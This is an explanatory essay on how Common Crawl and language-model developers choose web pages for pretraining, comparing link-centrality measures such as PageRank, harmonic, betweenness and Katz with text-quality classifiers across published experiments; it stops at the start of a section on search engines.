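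Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Common Crawl's link graph for the June, July and August crawls contains 235.0 million hosts, so most of the hosts in the graph supplied no page in August. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) describes the archive as neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it. The choice of pages affects many models. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla finding that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data.

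### How Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality

Common Crawl's first crawler, which began work in 2008, used PageRank. In 2017 the organisation built its own link graph for the first time and ranked pages by harmonic centrality, which Nagel (2017), in *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph*, described as less influenced by spam. The harmonic centrality of a host *v* is

*H*(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*u*, *v*)

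where the sum runs over every other host *u*, and *d*(*u*, *v*) is the number of links on the shortest path from *u* to *v*. A host that links directly to *v* adds 1, a host two links away adds 1/2, and a host with no path to *v* adds nothing.

Suppose four blogs link to a newspaper, and the newspaper links to a rose site. Two hobby sites with no incoming links link to a tulip site. The newspaper scores 4. The rose site scores 1 for the newspaper, which links to it directly, and 1/2 for each blog, which is two links away, for a total of 3. The tulip site scores only 2, although it has two incoming links and the rose site has one.

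The standard definition of a site's centrality score, by the mathematicians Paolo Boldi and Sebastiano Vigna, counts paths that lead to the site. If it counted paths leading away, anyone could raise their own score by linking out. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking* (Burns, 2026), a post about marketers who track these scores, instead describes a high-scoring site as one that can reach many others in few steps.

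Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* recommends harmonic centrality as harder to manipulate than PageRank. This is plausible for link farms, because prominent hosts have such large scores. If 100 million hosts can each reach the newspaper in three steps, they give it a score of about 33 million. If they can reach the rose site in four steps, that site gets about 25 million from a single link. A spammer who links 1,000 new hosts to the tulip site adds only 1,000 to its score.

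The same arithmetic makes a single link from a prominent host very valuable. Unlike PageRank, harmonic centrality doesn't divide a host's score among its links, so the rose site would score the same if the newspaper also linked to 10,000 other sites. The measure therefore doesn't account for how selective the linking host is, though selectivity is much of what makes a curated link informative. Common Crawl's graph also includes links to images, fonts and shared program code, so a host can become central by supplying web fonts to other sites.

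Common Crawl uses centrality mainly to decide how many pages to take from each site. Its engineer Sebastian Nagel explained the procedure in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, replying to Thrush (2022). The crawler keeps a database of addresses from earlier crawls, a small extra crawl just before each main one, and sitemaps (the lists of pages that site owners publish). An address drops out if the crawler has not come across it for 13 months. The harmonic centrality rank of each host or domain determines how many of its addresses the database may hold. Chance and ranking signals together determine which addresses get in.

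Before each crawl, a program scores every address in the database. It starts from a stored page score, adds a little for each day since the last fetch, and adds more if the crawler has never fetched the page. It subtracts a little for each day since the crawler last saw the address, and more if the page was missing or unchanged. The program then drops addresses below a threshold, sorts the rest by score, and takes the highest-scoring addresses from each host, up to a per-host limit.

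A link from any page the crawler visits may be enough for it to discover the rose page, but whether it has room to collect that page depends largely on the standing of the whole gardening site. Nagel wrote in a reply to Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, that a domain's rank determines how many of its addresses the crawler samples.

Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains still tend to be underrepresented in its archive. This is because its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners list what crawlers should leave alone, and limits how fast it sends requests to any one server.

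### Crawling by links, by chance and by text

*CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) tested whether links lead a crawler to useful training text. It simulated crawls over 900 million English pages and the links among them. The pages came from ClueWeb22, a stored part of the web drawn from a commercial search engine's index. Each crawl started from 10,000 random pages and collected 20 million. In every round, the crawler collected the 10,000 highest-scoring pages in its queue, then queued the pages they linked to.

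The crawlers differed only in how they scored the pages in their queues. They used the number of incoming links, a random number, or the rating of a quality classifier from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a benchmark for training data (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024). Yu and colleagues trained a language model with 411 million parameters on each collection and gave it 23 standard tests, rescaling the scores so that random guessing gets 0. For an upper bound, they trained a model on a sample from the 10% of all 900 million pages that the classifier rated highest.

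| How the crawler chose pages | Test score | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links | 0.156 | 69.5% |
| At random | 0.175 | 78.1% |
| Most incoming links, keeping the best-rated half of 40 million | 0.187 | 83.3% |
| At random, keeping the best-rated half of 40 million | 0.196 | 87.7% |
| Highest classifier rating | 0.213 | 95.3% |
| Upper bound | 0.224 | 100% |

Preferring pages with many incoming links was worse than having no preference. Yu and colleagues trained only one model per collection, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the order was the same when the crawlers fetched twice as many pages. The upper bound also depends on one classifier, the same one that guided the winning crawler, and a different classifier could have selected a better 10%.

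The number of incoming links served as a proxy for PageRank, and the two are closely correlated. Selecting pages by this number is cruder than Common Crawl's procedure, which limits the pages taken from each host and chooses partly at random. The result is therefore evidence against using popularity to measure a page's value for training, and less direct evidence against Common Crawl's procedure.

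The classifier-guided crawler must fetch a page before it can rate it, so it also fetches pages it never collects, which the table does not show. Yu and colleagues estimated that a crawler following incoming links would need 96 million pages to match the classifier-guided crawler's result. The classifier-guided crawler collected 21% as many pages but fetched 48% as many, including those it rated and never collected.

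The winning crawl still relied heavily on links. Highly rated pages tended to link to other highly rated pages, and the tendency extended to pages two links away. Almost all of the first 13 million pages the crawler collected were in the classifier's top 10%. This resembles the approximate isolation behind TrustRank, in that good pages lead to good pages. A crawler can use that pattern if something other than popularity determines which pages it starts from.

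### Judging a host from three pages

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) examines whether a crawler could save effort by judging whole hosts instead of individual pages. Ostendorff, a researcher at the Common Crawl Foundation, ran ten classifiers on 3.01 million pages from 532,628 hosts in Common Crawl's February/March 2024 crawl. Six rate a page's general usefulness for pretraining, and four rate how well it fits a topic such as science or medicine.

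The approach can work only if pages on the same host are alike. Ostendorff measured this with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between hosts / (variance between hosts + variance within hosts)

The measure is 1 if every page on a host has the same score, and 0 if knowing the host does not help predict a page's score. The ten classifiers gave values from 0.43 to 0.62, so about half of the variation in quality is between hosts.

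By a standard formula, the reliability of an average over *m* pages is *m* · ICC / (1 + (*m* − 1) · ICC). With an ICC of 0.5, the reliability is 0.5 for one page, 0.75 for three, 0.83 for five and 0.95 for twenty, so extra pages soon add little. In the data, the share of good pages in a three-page sample correlated at 0.53 with the share among the host's other pages. The correlation rose to 0.57 with five pages and levelled off at 15 to 20.

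Ostendorff then simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages, and compared ways of selecting hosts. Taking hosts in order of harmonic centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as taking them at random, depending on the classifier. A crawler given each host's true quality in advance would have collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. The centrality order also covered 223 top-level domains (address endings such as .uk), compared with 422 for the random order.

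Sampling a few pages from each host worked far better than choosing hosts by centrality. Ostendorff's proposed crawler fetches three pages from every host, rates them, and then crawls the hosts with the best samples in full. At small budgets, it collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as a crawler that treated all hosts equally. This advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew, because choosing hosts well matters less when a crawler can fetch nearly everything. Crawling the most central hosts in full was hardly better than treating all hosts equally.

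Common Crawl has received data from a project that judged Arabic-language domains in a similar way. GPT-4o labelled sampled pages from each domain, and the project classified the domain as "Accept" or "Reject" based on the majority of labels.

Ostendorff's simulations used only pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and they left out hosts with very few such pages. Three pages might be a poorer guide to a host that the crawler has barely visited. The simulations also did not measure how well centrality helps a crawler discover new sites. A central host full of dull pages can still link to hundreds of good sites that the crawler would otherwise miss, and Ostendorff suggests that centrality may remain useful for finding them.

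### 58 million uncrawled pages

Ostendorff also compared, for each of 5.65 million hosts in the same 2024 crawl, the fraction of known addresses that Common Crawl had fetched with the fraction of fetched pages that passed GneissWeb, a quality filter from IBM. The correlation was −0.08. On the least-crawled hosts, typically 20% of fetched pages passed the filter, compared with 4% on the large majority of hosts that Common Crawl had crawled almost completely.

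If the unfetched pages on each host are as good as the fetched ones, this crawl missed about 58 million high-quality pages. About 62% of them are on 369,534 hosts (6.5% of the total) with low coverage and high quality. News publishers and scholarly repositories are prominent among these hosts, and the .uk domain accounts for 23% of the missed pages. Five other crawls between 2021 and 2024 had similar gaps.

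The estimate is uncertain because nobody has looked at the missing pages. A large news site might have 50,000 good articles in its archive and a million near-empty tag pages, and the crawler may have fetched mostly articles. The estimate also ignores limits on how fast a crawler may fetch from one server, so a crawler that respects those limits may be unable to reach some of the pages. For scale, 58 million is 2% to 3% of the two to three billion pages in a typical crawl.

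Common Crawl designed its crawl to provide a broad sample for many kinds of research, not to train language models. A linguist studying everyday writing, for example, might want the pages that a quality filter rejects. Ostendorff therefore calls the mismatch expected and not a defect.

### How language distorts the comparison

Centrality may look worse than it is because most quality classifiers learned from English text and rate other languages erratically. The DCLM classifier gave the typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and the typical English host 0.0005. Ostendorff calculated how harmonic centrality correlates with quality scores for all hosts together and for each language group separately:

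| Classifier | All hosts | English hosts | Non-English hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | −0.083 | +0.064 | +0.017 |
| GneissWeb quality | +0.021 | +0.072 | +0.017 |
| FineWeb-Edu | +0.122 | +0.237 | +0.023 |
| Nemotron quality | +0.167 | +0.127 | +0.012 |

For DCLM, the correlation with link centrality is slightly positive among English hosts and among non-English hosts, but negative when the two groups are combined. This can happen if English hosts are more central on average, because the combined figure then mostly compares central English hosts, which DCLM rates low, with less central non-English hosts, which it rates high. The Nemotron classifier favours English instead, so its combined correlation is higher than the correlation within either group. For two multilingual classifiers, the correlations on non-English hosts were clearer, at +0.137 and +0.186.

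Language explains the negative sign for DCLM, but the correlations are weak even among English hosts, where the highest is about 0.24. Language also can't explain why the crawler that followed incoming links did so badly in the simulation by Yu and colleagues, because all the pages in it were English. Ostendorff's other explanation, that the most central hosts contain a mixture of good and bad pages, fits that result better. Facebook and YouTube, for example, are among the most central hosts on the web, but their prominence is weak evidence of the quality of any one page on them.

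Centrality is at least stable. Ostendorff compared host rankings in link graphs up to about 15 months apart and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. Hosts evidently keep a similar overall standing despite the rapid turnover in individual links that Kondrup and colleagues found.

### PageRank as a filter

Li and colleagues compared filters for crawled web text. They applied each filter separately to Common Crawl pages collected before 2023, then trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the filtered text. They used the same training procedure each time, so differences in test scores should come mainly from the data. The scores are averages over 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

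| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Top 20% of pages by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| No further filter | 27.5 |
| Asking a language model whether a page is useful | 28.6 |
| Keeping text that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| Best text classifier | 30.2 |

Li and colleagues had already used simple rules to remove spam and broken text from the pages in the "no further filter" row, and had deleted duplicates. The rules had probably removed some of the pages PageRank would have excluded, so PageRank may have had less to contribute. Even so, it was the worst of the seven filters they compared, lowering the score by 1.4 points.

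Keeping the top 20% by PageRank also concentrates the training text on a limited set of prominent sites. A model may learn less from these similar pages than from a random selection, even if each page is slightly better. Another possible reason, which Ostendorff suggests, is that PageRank correlates positively with quality among hosts that share a top-level domain, but mixing domains hides the correlation.

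The winning classifier was trained partly on highly voted Reddit posts as examples of good text. It therefore also depended on people's selections, so the comparison was not simply between human choices and machine judgment.

### Mixing central and peripheral hosts

In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) tried using centrality to balance a dataset rather than to pick its best pages. Their method, WebGraphMix, mixes text from the most and least central hosts. They reasoned that a model would learn widely used patterns of language from central hosts and specialised knowledge from peripheral ones.

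They measured centrality in two ways. Betweenness centrality counts how often a host lies on the shortest paths between other hosts:

*c*(*v*) = Σ σ(*s*, *t* | *v*) / σ(*s*, *t*)

The sum runs over all pairs of other hosts *s* and *t*. σ(*s*, *t*) is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t*, and σ(*s*, *t* | *v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. A host scores high if it connects parts of the web that have few other links between them.

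Katz centrality gives a host a fixed amount plus a fraction of the score of every host that links to it:

*c*(*v*) = η · Σ *c*(*u*) + τ

The sum runs over the hosts *u* that link to *v*, τ is the fixed amount, and η is a fraction small enough to keep the scores from growing without limit. The equation is similar to PageRank's, except that a host passes on the same fraction of its score through every link, however many links it has.

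In the example with the newspaper, the measures disagree about the other sites. The Katz scores assume η = 1/2 and τ = 1.

| Site | Incoming links | Harmonic | Betweenness | Katz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rose site | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Tulip site | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each blog or hobby site | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The newspaper has a betweenness of 4 because each blog's only path to the rose site runs through it. The rose site scores 0 because it has no outgoing links.

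Badoni and colleagues found that Facebook, Google, YouTube, LinkedIn and the English Wikipedia were among the hosts with the highest betweenness on the real web. Hosts with the lowest betweenness included a performing-arts company and a personal site of creative writing. Computing Katz centrality took under three hours on one graphics processor, and computing betweenness took under six hours on four. Training one of the larger test models took about 90 hours on four processors.

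The researchers used pages from the same pre-2023 pool as Li and colleagues and also trained models with 1.4 billion parameters. The scores below are plain averages over 23 tests, so they are not comparable with the rescaled ones above.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most central hosts (Katz) | 39.2% |
| Most central hosts (betweenness) | 39.4% |
| Top hosts by a stand-in for PageRank | 39.6% |
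| Random | 39.8% |
| Least central hosts (betweenness) | 40.0% |
| Least central hosts (Katz) | 40.5% |
| Half most central, half least central (betweenness) | 41.4% |
| Quality classifier alone | 42.3% |
| Betweenness mix combined with the classifier | 43.8% |

Text from only the most central hosts did slightly worse than randomly selected text, and text from the least central hosts did slightly better. This agrees with the poor results for PageRank as a filter. The equal mix beat random selection by 1.6 points, and the classifier alone beat it by 2.5. Combining centrality with the classifier added another 1.5 points, so most of the rise from 39.8% to 43.8% came from the classifier.

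Three of the 23 tests account for more than half of the mix's advantage over random text, and two account for over 60% of its advantage over the classifier alone. Those two are BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, and CommonsenseQA, which offers five possible answers. The classifier-only model scored 50.8% and 21.9% on them, about what guessing would achieve. On the other 21 tests, the combined method's average advantage over the classifier alone is only about 0.6 points.

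Badoni and colleagues tried 18 combinations of centrality and classifier scores at this size, and all of them beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. They take this as evidence that centrality adds something the classifier misses. But all 18 comparisons use the same classifier-only model, so the same pattern could appear if that model scored low by chance.

Centrality also has little effect because of how the scores are combined. The formula rescales each score *s* to *e*^(*s* − highest score). Facebook has the highest listed betweenness, 0.198, while most hosts score below 0.00001. Taken literally, the formula gives Facebook about 1 and nearly every other host about 0.82. Multiplying a page's classifier score by a number that hardly varies leaves the ranking of most pages almost unchanged.

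Results from smaller models add to the doubt. With 412 million parameters, the equal betweenness mix scored 31.5%, one point below random selection, and the best of the six mixes beat random selection by only 0.1 points. Badoni and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more because they can absorb more varied text. But with two model sizes and one reported score per recipe, chance explains the difference equally well. Using links to keep a dataset varied is still worth pursuing, because what links record is better suited to that than to ranking quality.

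### Older crawls and benchmark scores

These experiments measured how much text helps models pass standard tests, either directly or with classifiers meant to predict this. They used text from before the recent growth in generated pages. The DCLM and WebGraphMix experiments used crawls from before 2023, ClueWeb22 dates from 2022, and the newest crawl in Ostendorff's study is from 2024. None recorded whether a person wrote a page or whether its claims were true, so they cannot show whether links identify human or honest sources.

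Text classifiers could lose some of their advantage as generated text spreads, because a language model can write a clear, well-organised explanation of rose pruning in seconds. The DCLM classifier may be especially likely to score such text highly, because its good examples include instruction data, the kind of question-and-answer text that developers use to train chatbots. A generated page could still help a model pass tests, at least until the training data contains thousands of near-copies.

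Ostendorff's three-page sample has a similar weakness. Someone could fill a new host with a million fluent generated pages, and any three of them might qualify it for a full crawl. Common Crawl's present limits offer some protection because they allow only a small number of pages from a host with few links from elsewhere, regardless of how many pages it has. A crawler could use both methods, sampling pages to find good hosts and using centrality to cap how much it takes from hosts that few others link to. Ostendorff proposes combining sampling with centrality-based exploration but has not tested it.

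The balance between central and peripheral hosts may also have changed. Generated text is now more common on domains with low PageRank, so repeating the WebGraphMix recipe on a 2026 crawl would probably bring in more of it from the peripheral half than from the central half. Avoiding peripheral hosts would reduce the share of generated text, but it would also exclude the small personal and specialist sites that made peripheral text useful.

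## Human selection as the model of good text

The text classifier that beat PageRank in Li and colleagues' tests also depends on human choices, but unlike a link-based measure, it can score a page that nobody has linked to or voted for.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the standard procedure. A team takes the chosen texts as positive examples and random web pages as negative ones. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learns to tell the two groups apart. The team then scores every page in the crawl and keeps the highest-scoring fraction. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, an ideal classifier would give a page *x* the score

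*s*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) / (*c*(*x*) + *w*(*x*))

where *c*(*x*) is how common pages like *x* are in the chosen collection and *w*(*x*) is how common they are on the web.

The classifier's score for a type of text depends only on the ratio of its frequency in the collection to its frequency on the web, so the classifier favours text that distinguishes the collection from the web, even if that text is not typical of the collection. Suppose biographies make up 2% of the chosen texts and 1% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 1% of the chosen texts and 0.1% of the web. Biographies score 0.67 and physics problems 0.91, although the people who built the collection chose twice as many biographies.

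### From Reddit links to a filter for the whole web

The best-known early example is WebText, which OpenAI built in 2019 to train GPT-2. OpenAI selected the pages without a classifier, taking those that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). That threshold is low, but it meant that someone had thought each page worth posting and a few other people had agreed, which can't be assumed of a random page from Common Crawl. The drawback was that the number of links Reddit users had posted limited the dataset's size.

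For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, stretched the same choices over Common Crawl. Their positive examples were WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books, and their negative examples were unfiltered crawl pages. They left the final decision partly to chance. They kept a page if a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and occasionally a large one, was greater than 1 − *s*. With the setting they chose, the probability of keeping a page works out as

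*P*(keep) = 1 / (2 − *s*)⁹

Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that looked unlike the examples. They kept every page with a score of 1, 42% of pages with a score of 0.9, less than 3% of those with 0.5, and about one in 500 of those with 0. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

They also gave most of the curated sources extra weight. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, divided as follows:

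| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Share of available text | Share of training | Times seen, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (expanded WebText) | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The average number of times GPT-3 was trained on each token of a source is the source's share of the training mix multiplied by 300 billion tokens and divided by the source's size in tokens. For Common Crawl this is 0.60 × 300 / 410 = 0.44, so GPT-3 was trained on less than half of the filtered crawl. For WebText2 it is 0.22 × 300 / 19 = 3.5, which is too far above the reported 2.9 for rounding to explain. By either figure, a token from a page that Reddit users had linked to counted about seven or eight times as much as a token from the filtered crawl. Reddit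 votes therefore influenced GPT-3 both through the filter applied to Common Crawl and through WebText2, which made up about a fifth of the training mix.

Other developers adapted the recipe. For *GLaM* (2021), Google trained its classifier on Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and also used a Pareto draw to let some low-scoring pages through. The team set its mixture weights partly to avoid repeating small sources such as Wikipedia too often. *The Pile* (2021) presented a free collection of 22 datasets, including OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText. Models trained on the Pile did significantly better than models trained on raw or filtered Common Crawl. Developers reused its datasets and weighted them heavily. According to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), OpenWebText2 supplied 19.3% of that model's training text, and training went through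 the dataset 3.6 times.

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA team used a source closer to a curated link. The positive examples for their classifier were pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references. An editor had picked each page to support a particular statement, but the classifier was trained only on the pages' text, without the statements or citations.

### Comparing sets of positive examples

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of positive examples matters. They trained a separate classifier on each set of examples, kept the 10% of pages it scored highest, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on those pages. The main score is the same average over 22 tests that they used to compare filters. MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options each, so guessing gets about 25%.

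| Positive examples | Main score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data and upvoted Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (similar to GPT-3's) | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The explanations come from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people answer questions in plain language. Voters there judge the text itself, whereas a vote on a WebText link could mean that the page was useful, funny or outrageous. The instruction data comes from OpenHermes 2.5, which was generated by a language model according to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models. The best classifier in the comparison therefore learned partly from people's votes and partly from machine-written text. The table does not show how much each half contributed.

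Choosing pages for their likeness to Wikipedia or to pages that Reddit users had linked to, as in the two lowest rows, apparently did no good. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, models of the same size scored 36.9 when trained on RefinedWeb, a dataset cleaned with rules and no quality classifier. With the best positive examples, keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

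Adding curated sources directly to the training text, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, helped only when the crawled text was poor. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the crawled text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. With models of 1.4 billion parameters, this raised the main test score by 2.2 points for C4, an older and lightly filtered dataset, and by 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 for their own best-filtered data. Even excellent sources can be a worse use of training time than well-filtered web text, at least when the aim is to do well on these tests.

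They also found that people's quality ratings were of limited use in selecting good training data. This weakens the case for treating human judgment as the standard, but only when the goal is to raise test scores.

### The style without the choice

Suppose 500 gardeners have linked to one page on pruning roses, and a language model wrote another this morning in the same clear style. A ranking based on links can distinguish the two pages. A text classifier gives them about the same score because it learned only how human-chosen pages read, and the text doesn't show the effort and risk behind each choice.

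Nait Saada and colleagues found that the classifier's scores do not even measure closeness to the chosen texts well. They trained 350-million-parameter models on text filtered with increasing strictness. The models generally did better on a test of school science questions, but for most collections of chosen texts, they did not keep getting better at predicting those texts. With two of the collections, models trained on strictly filtered text predicted the chosen texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered data. The ratio in the formula explains this, because strict filtering selects pages like the part of the collection that least resembles the web, and that part also happens to be closest to the test questions.

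The researchers then tried a stricter test of quality. A model should learn faster from cleaner text, and training on it should help the model predict even dirty text. This held for mixtures the researchers made from clean and dirty documents, but not for text sorted by a quality classifier. They concluded that the classifier's scores are closer to a measure of style or subject than of quality.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about machine-written text. The researchers had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B, which was told to keep the information and change only the presentation, rewrite 100,000 random documents from FineWeb, a large web dataset, in the style of Wikipedia. They then ran three quality classifiers on both versions of each document. One was the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was trained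 to predict a language model's ratings of how educational pages are, on a scale from 0 to 5. The other two work similarly.

All three classifiers scored the rewrites higher on average than the originals. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 with the other two. With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and a little over 7% of the documents that had originally scored 2 or less passed after being rewritten. Scores rose in each of 26 subject areas.

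Part of the problem is the language models that supply the ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 of the documents most affected by the rewriting, with three raters per document. On average, the students gave ratings 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did with the same instructions.

These results show a real but limited weakness, since most low-scoring documents still failed after rewriting. Some rewrites may also have deserved a higher score, because a clearly organised text is easier to learn from. Every rewrite started from an existing web page, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about pages that a language model writes from scratch. Those pages could score higher, because the model can choose the subject as well as the style.

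The usual filters do not check documents for correctness. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined text and code from tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers, including deliberately wrong code. It found that public filtering pipelines kept or dropped documents based on their format, and that wrong code in a normal format passed about as often as real code.

Collecting new human choices, for instance by rebuilding WebText from this year's Reddit links, might avoid these problems, but people now link to generated pages too, knowingly or not. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages and 6.1% of .edu pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share among pages that Reddit users link to could be much lower, but it is unlikely to be zero, whereas the original WebText dates from before chatbots.

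### Whose writing passes

People's choices of text reflect who they are, and a classifier trained on those choices applies their preferences to everyone else's writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not match other reasonable standards, such as whether a news source is factual or a book has won a literary prize. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), such filters may remove good text in dialect or colloquial language.

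*AboutMe* (2024) extended this objection from schools to the wider web. Its researchers collected self-descriptions from 10.3 million website owners and compared how ten filters treated their pages. Some quality classifiers acted like topic filters, and some language filters missed English text from some regions.

A narrow filter can also harm the model. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* that the DCLM classifier, which won Li and colleagues' comparison, discards too many programming pages. Models trained on its selection were worse at code than models trained on text chosen for variety. This is unsurprising, since the posts from Reddit's Explain Like I'm Five forum used to train the classifier rarely discuss code.

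Developers who use these filters reply that filtered data trains better models. Li and colleagues used their best filter to train a model with 7 billion parameters that answered 64% of the MMLU questions correctly. Llama 3 8B, a comparable model from Meta, got 66% but took 6.6 times as much computing to train. This is strong evidence that filtering reduces the computing needed, but it does not answer the objection about whose writing gets dropped, because a filter can raise average scores while removing whole communities' text.

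Benchmark scores may also overstate how well the filters work. *Gaperon* mixed benchmark questions into a large body of web text and ranked all of it with four quality classifiers. Classifiers that help models learn efficiently tended to rank the benchmark questions higher, so a model trained on strictly filtered text may have already seen the questions it is tested on. Li and colleagues had checked for this by removing text that overlapped with two benchmarks, and their model's scores did not fall. Copied questions therefore probably do not explain its results, although text that only resembles the questions could still help.

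The advantage of filtering also depends on how much computing power a developer has. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time and measured how well the models predicted text from three other datasets. Small models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with the unfiltered sample, which suggests that a large enough model can train on poor text without learning less from the rest.

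The strictest filter was at a disadvantage in this experiment because it left only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, which a model training on 10 billion tokens would have to read about 700 times. But the unfiltered text also worked better than text from a looser filter that kept 13%, and this held for sufficiently large models when the researchers increased the sample to 10 billion tokens.

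Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on the more loosely filtered data at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs so far at about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 2,000 times smaller, so developers will have reason to filter for years. Their crawl data predates 2023, and they say it is unclear whether a larger share of generated text would do harm. They do expect harm from false text that looks like good text, which was rare in their data but which anyone can now produce easily.

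### What developers disclose and what crawlers can reach

Few developers now publish a table like GPT-3's. Li and colleagues noted that the training sets of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models are not public and that the documentation describes them coarsely or not at all. Outsiders can download these models but cannot work out how often training used pages that people had recommended.

Developers of more open models reveal more. *Olmo 3* (2025) gets most of its pretraining text from Common Crawl and closely follows the DCLM steps. Filtering by length, symbols, repetition and language left 38.7 billion documents, about 15% of the starting number. IBM's *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DCLM classifier with its own, trained on machine-generated text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. The positive examples in *MiniCPM4* (2025) include instruction data, Explain Like I'm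 Five posts, real teaching materials and textbook-style text written by language models.

Upvotes on one Reddit forum are the most visible remaining sign of the public's choices in these recipes. Language models now supply much of the rest of the quality signal by writing examples or rating pages, which probably makes the filters more likely to accept generated text.

Some sites where people record their choices now charge for access. Reddit agreed in 2024 to license its posts to Google and OpenAI. OpenAI also has agreements with publishers such as News Corp and the Financial Times, and the Wikimedia Foundation sells high-volume access to Wikipedia through Wikimedia Enterprise. A licence gives a developer access to a text, but it does not show the public how much weight the text gets in training.

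Other sites refuse crawlers altogether. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that, between 2023 and 2024, over 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in the C4 dataset became fully off limits to crawlers. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. In August, McKay and Spina (2026) wrote in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* that, from 15 September, Cloudflare would block AI crawlers by default on pages that carry advertising.

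According to McKay and Spina, sites that contain misinformation are far less likely to ban AI crawlers. If so, blocking lowers the average quality of what a crawler can collect, even if no site gets worse. A Reddit post or a Wikipedia reference can still show that somebody valued an article, but a developer who respects the block cannot train on it. The classifier will instead select pages that resemble the article, and these may include generated text, since its publishers have little reason to block crawlers.

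### Links as training examples

Some researchers have trained models on links directly. In *LinkBERT* (2022), Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang started from BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. They gave their model pairs of passages in which the second continued the first, came from a document the first linked to, or came from a random document. The model had to fill in missing words and classify each pair as one of these three types. Facts about a subject are often spread over several linked pages, so this gave the model practice in combining them. Trained with Wikipedia's links, it scored about five percentage points higher than BERT on two question-answering tests. The researchers also trained a version on citations between medical papers.

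Search programs can learn from anchor text, the clickable words of a link. When a blogger links the words "how to prune old roses" to a page, the words resemble a search query and the page is an answer that a person picked. Millions of such pairs can train a program to match queries with pages without anyone labeling the pairs. Many pairs are useless because the words are "click here" or a template produced the link, so researchers have to filter them out first.

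Unlike the quality classifier, both methods keep track of which page a person linked to which. But they use this to learn how pages relate to one another, not how good they are. A link to a generated page on roses is as useful for this purpose as a link to a gardener's own notes on roses.

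## How search engines and AI answers weight links and sources

A team building a training dataset selects pages once, but a search engine or chatbot selects them again for every question. If someone asks when to prune roses, the software has to narrow billions of pages to the few that a person or a language model will read. It does this in stages, and links matter in only some of them.

### From index to citation

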